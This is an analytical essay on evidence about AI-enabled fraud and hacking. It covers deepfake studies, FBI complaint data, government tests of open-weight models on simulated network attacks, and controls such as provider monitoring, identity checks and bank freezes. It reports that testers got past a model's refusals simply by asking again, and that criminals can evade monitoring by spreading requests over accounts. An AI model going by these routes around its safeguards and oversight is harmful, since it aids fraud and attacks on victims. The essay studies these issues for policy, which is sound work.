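People are also poor at spotting fakes from very small models. Puri cites a 2023 experiment by Bray and colleagues in which people identified fake faces about 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing, although the model that made the faces had fewer than a billion parameters. In a 2024 experiment by Warren and colleagues, people caught about 60 per cent of the synthetic recordings in one collection, some of which were made by a model with fewer than 10 million parameters. Participants in both experiments knew they were looking for fakes. Someone who gets a panicked call from what sounds like their son has no such warning, although they can hang up and call him back.

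The evidence on phishing is less direct. Heiding and colleagues found in 2024 that Claude 3.5, a hosted model from Anthropic, wrote targeted phishing emails as persuasive as those of human experts. Puri reasons that small models can probably do the same, because several open ones had since overtaken Claude 3.5 in a public ranking of chatbots. But a ranking of which answers users like doesn't measure success at fraud. Repeating Heiding's experiment with a small model would be a much better test.

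### How much reported crime involves AI

Reported internet crime cost $21 billion in 2025, across more than a million complaints, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, including $632 million from investment fraud. These made up about 2 per cent of all complaints and 4 per cent of losses.

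The true share could be well above 4 per cent, because many victims never learn that they were talking to software. It could also be lower, since a complaint that mentions AI doesn't prove that the criminal used it.

The trends are mixed. Losses to investment fraud rose from $4.6 billion in 2023 to $8.6 billion in 2025, but criminals who impersonate executives or suppliers by email, as in the Ubiquiti case, took about $3 billion in each of those years. Phishing complaints fell by more than a third, though the losses reported in them rose. Puri cites a security company's claim that phishing increased by 1,265 per cent in the year to September 2023. The FBI's later figures don't show that AI has transformed email fraud to anything like that extent.

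### Hacking with models that need a server

The evidence on cyberattacks concerns much larger open-weight models. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading ones, GLM-5.2 (released in June) and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that they performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

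AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and it matched models released four months earlier. AISI also tested it in The Last Ones, a simulated company network where a model has to complete 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI warns that the comparison doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large improvements it saw in two closed models in April.

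A larger open model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, soon did better. In joint tests by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the leading models did so for 20 flaws on average.

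Those results show that an open model can sometimes take over a small, badly defended network if somebody gives it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders or alarms, so the results don't show what the model could do against a well-run company.

Kimi K3 won't run on a gaming card. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Even at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, over ninety times as much as the largest model Puri calls small. Holding them would take 18 H100s, or fewer of the newer chips with more memory. AISI published no results for models that fit on a home computer, so its findings don't show that a laptop is enough for serious hacking.

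Needing a server is a small obstacle if one can be rented. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5. But renting involves another company, which might notice suspicious activity.

### Which controls apply to which models

| Control | Hosted model | Large open model on a rented server | Small model on the user's own computer |
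|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring by the model's provider | Yes | Only if the server company does it | No |
| Identity checks by cloud companies | Rarely needed, since the provider has an account | Yes | No |
| Safeguards before weights are published | Not applicable | Partly, until someone removes them | Partly, until someone removes them |
| Action by banks, police and platforms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
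| Faster software updates | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some providers already monitor how their models are used. OpenAI, for example, has closed the accounts of government-linked groups that used its models for cyberattacks. A provider can see the requests and improve its filters as criminals change their methods. But a script for a fraudulent phone call can look much like one for honest telemarketing, and Ansari notes that a user can spread suspicious requests over many accounts. The number of closed accounts also doesn't show how many crimes the closures prevented, because some users may have switched to an open model.

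Cloud companies could help with large open models by checking customers' identities, as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. But Ansari points out that few customers train large models and those who do sign up for long jobs, whereas requests to run a model are short, numerous and often sent by other software. Someone who rents a server for an afternoon to attack a network looks like any small company trying out a new model.

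A verified name would still give the police a lead and might deter some people. Criminals could get around identity checks by using stolen identities or a foreign cloud company. Monitoring what each customer does with a model would be much more intrusive than recording who rents the chips. There is little or no evidence yet on how well identity checks work against AI misuse, but a government could gather some at low cost by having investigators try to rent servers under false names.

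### What a developer can do before publishing the weights

Once a model's weights are public, most of the remaining protection comes from training it to refuse harmful requests, and AISI confirms that users can often undo this training easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks either.

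A developer could instead delay publishing a model's weights or not publish them at all. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes publishing weights in stages, with more openness for models that have been shown to be safe. This would preserve some of the benefits of open models, which researchers can study closely and companies can run without sending their data to anyone.

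Kimi K3 shows that testing a model achieves little if the results have no consequences. On 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, the British and American institutes published an assessment reporting that the model would attempt attacks. Moonshot released the weights anyway. The model's licence requires some businesses that host it for others to sign a separate agreement, which Moonshot could use to demand monitoring. But the requirement doesn't apply to internal use, and a criminal would ignore it.

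Release decisions can help limit hacking, where only the strongest open models are close to being dangerous, but they can do very little about fraud. Phi-2 and Mistral 7B, the text models in Puri's simulation, have been public since 2023, and a model that can write business emails can also write dishonest ones.

### Banks, platforms and software updates

Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, concludes that in the long run governments will have to control the resources people need to cause harm with AI models more than the models. For fraud, those resources are bank accounts, phone numbers and social media profiles. Controls on them also have the best results so far, and they work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the message.

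When a victim reports a fraudulent transfer quickly, the FBI can ask the receiving bank to freeze the money. In 2025 it did this in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million, or 58 per cent. In one case a couple buying a house sent over $449,000 to people posing as their lawyers, and the bank froze the whole amount.

The FBI intervened in only a small fraction of the roughly one million complaints, and victims do not always get frozen money back. Bank freezes also work less well against AI-related fraud than against other kinds, because about three quarters of the reported AI-related losses involved cryptocurrency, and often no bank can stop a cryptocurrency payment.

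A second programme tries to reach victims of cryptocurrency fraud before they lose more. In 2025 the FBI warned 3,780 people who were sending money to fake investment schemes, 78 per cent of whom hadn't known it was a fraud. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each. The estimate relies on a guess about what they would otherwise have lost, but even a third of that amount would far exceed the cost of the phone calls.

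Social media companies could do something similar against influence campaigns by making it harder to create fake accounts in large numbers. Success is harder to measure, because the number of accounts a company removes doesn't show how many people the remaining accounts influenced.

The main defence against hacking is to repair flaws before attackers use them. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, have warned that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. Open models lag behind the best closed models by four to seven months, which gives defenders that long to use the closed models first. Many organisations take longer than that to update old equipment, and a hospital can't always switch off a machine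 to repair it.

Software updates would probably help a great deal against attacks that use today's open models. The Chrome flaws in the Kimi K3 test were already known, so an up-to-date browser would have protected users against most or all of them. But nobody has measured how many successful AI attacks would be prevented if users updated sooner. AISI could get a first estimate by rerunning the same models on The Last Ones with some of its flaws repaired and an alarm system switched on.

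### What data from real crimes would settle

Puri and the defenders of compute thresholds disagree partly because the models criminals use are rarely known. The FBI sorts AI-related complaints by type of crime, not by model. Bengio and colleagues consider AI-assisted scams and blackmail well documented, but found little systematic data on how common or serious they are. DeepNude is one of the few cases in which the model is known, and that model was small.

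Police could collect better data from the computers they already seize. The FBI and Indian investigators made about 175 arrests in 13 joint operations against fraudulent call centres in 2025. In a sample of such cases, investigators could record the name and size of the model and whether the gang used a hosted model, rented a server or ran a model on its own machines. They could also compare how many victims each worker handled with and without AI. The sample would over-represent careless criminals, who may be more likely to use an ordinary chatbot account, so AI companies would also need to share what they know about the accounts they close.

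If most gangs used hosted models, better monitoring by providers would be worth paying for, and the largest developers would remain the right companies to regulate. If gangs instead ran large open models on rented servers, that would be a reason to try identity checks. If the seized computers mostly held small models, Puri would be right that compute rules miss the problem, and the money would be better spent on freezing transfers and warning victims. If workers with AI defrauded no more people than workers without it, there would be little reason to make special rules for AI fraud.
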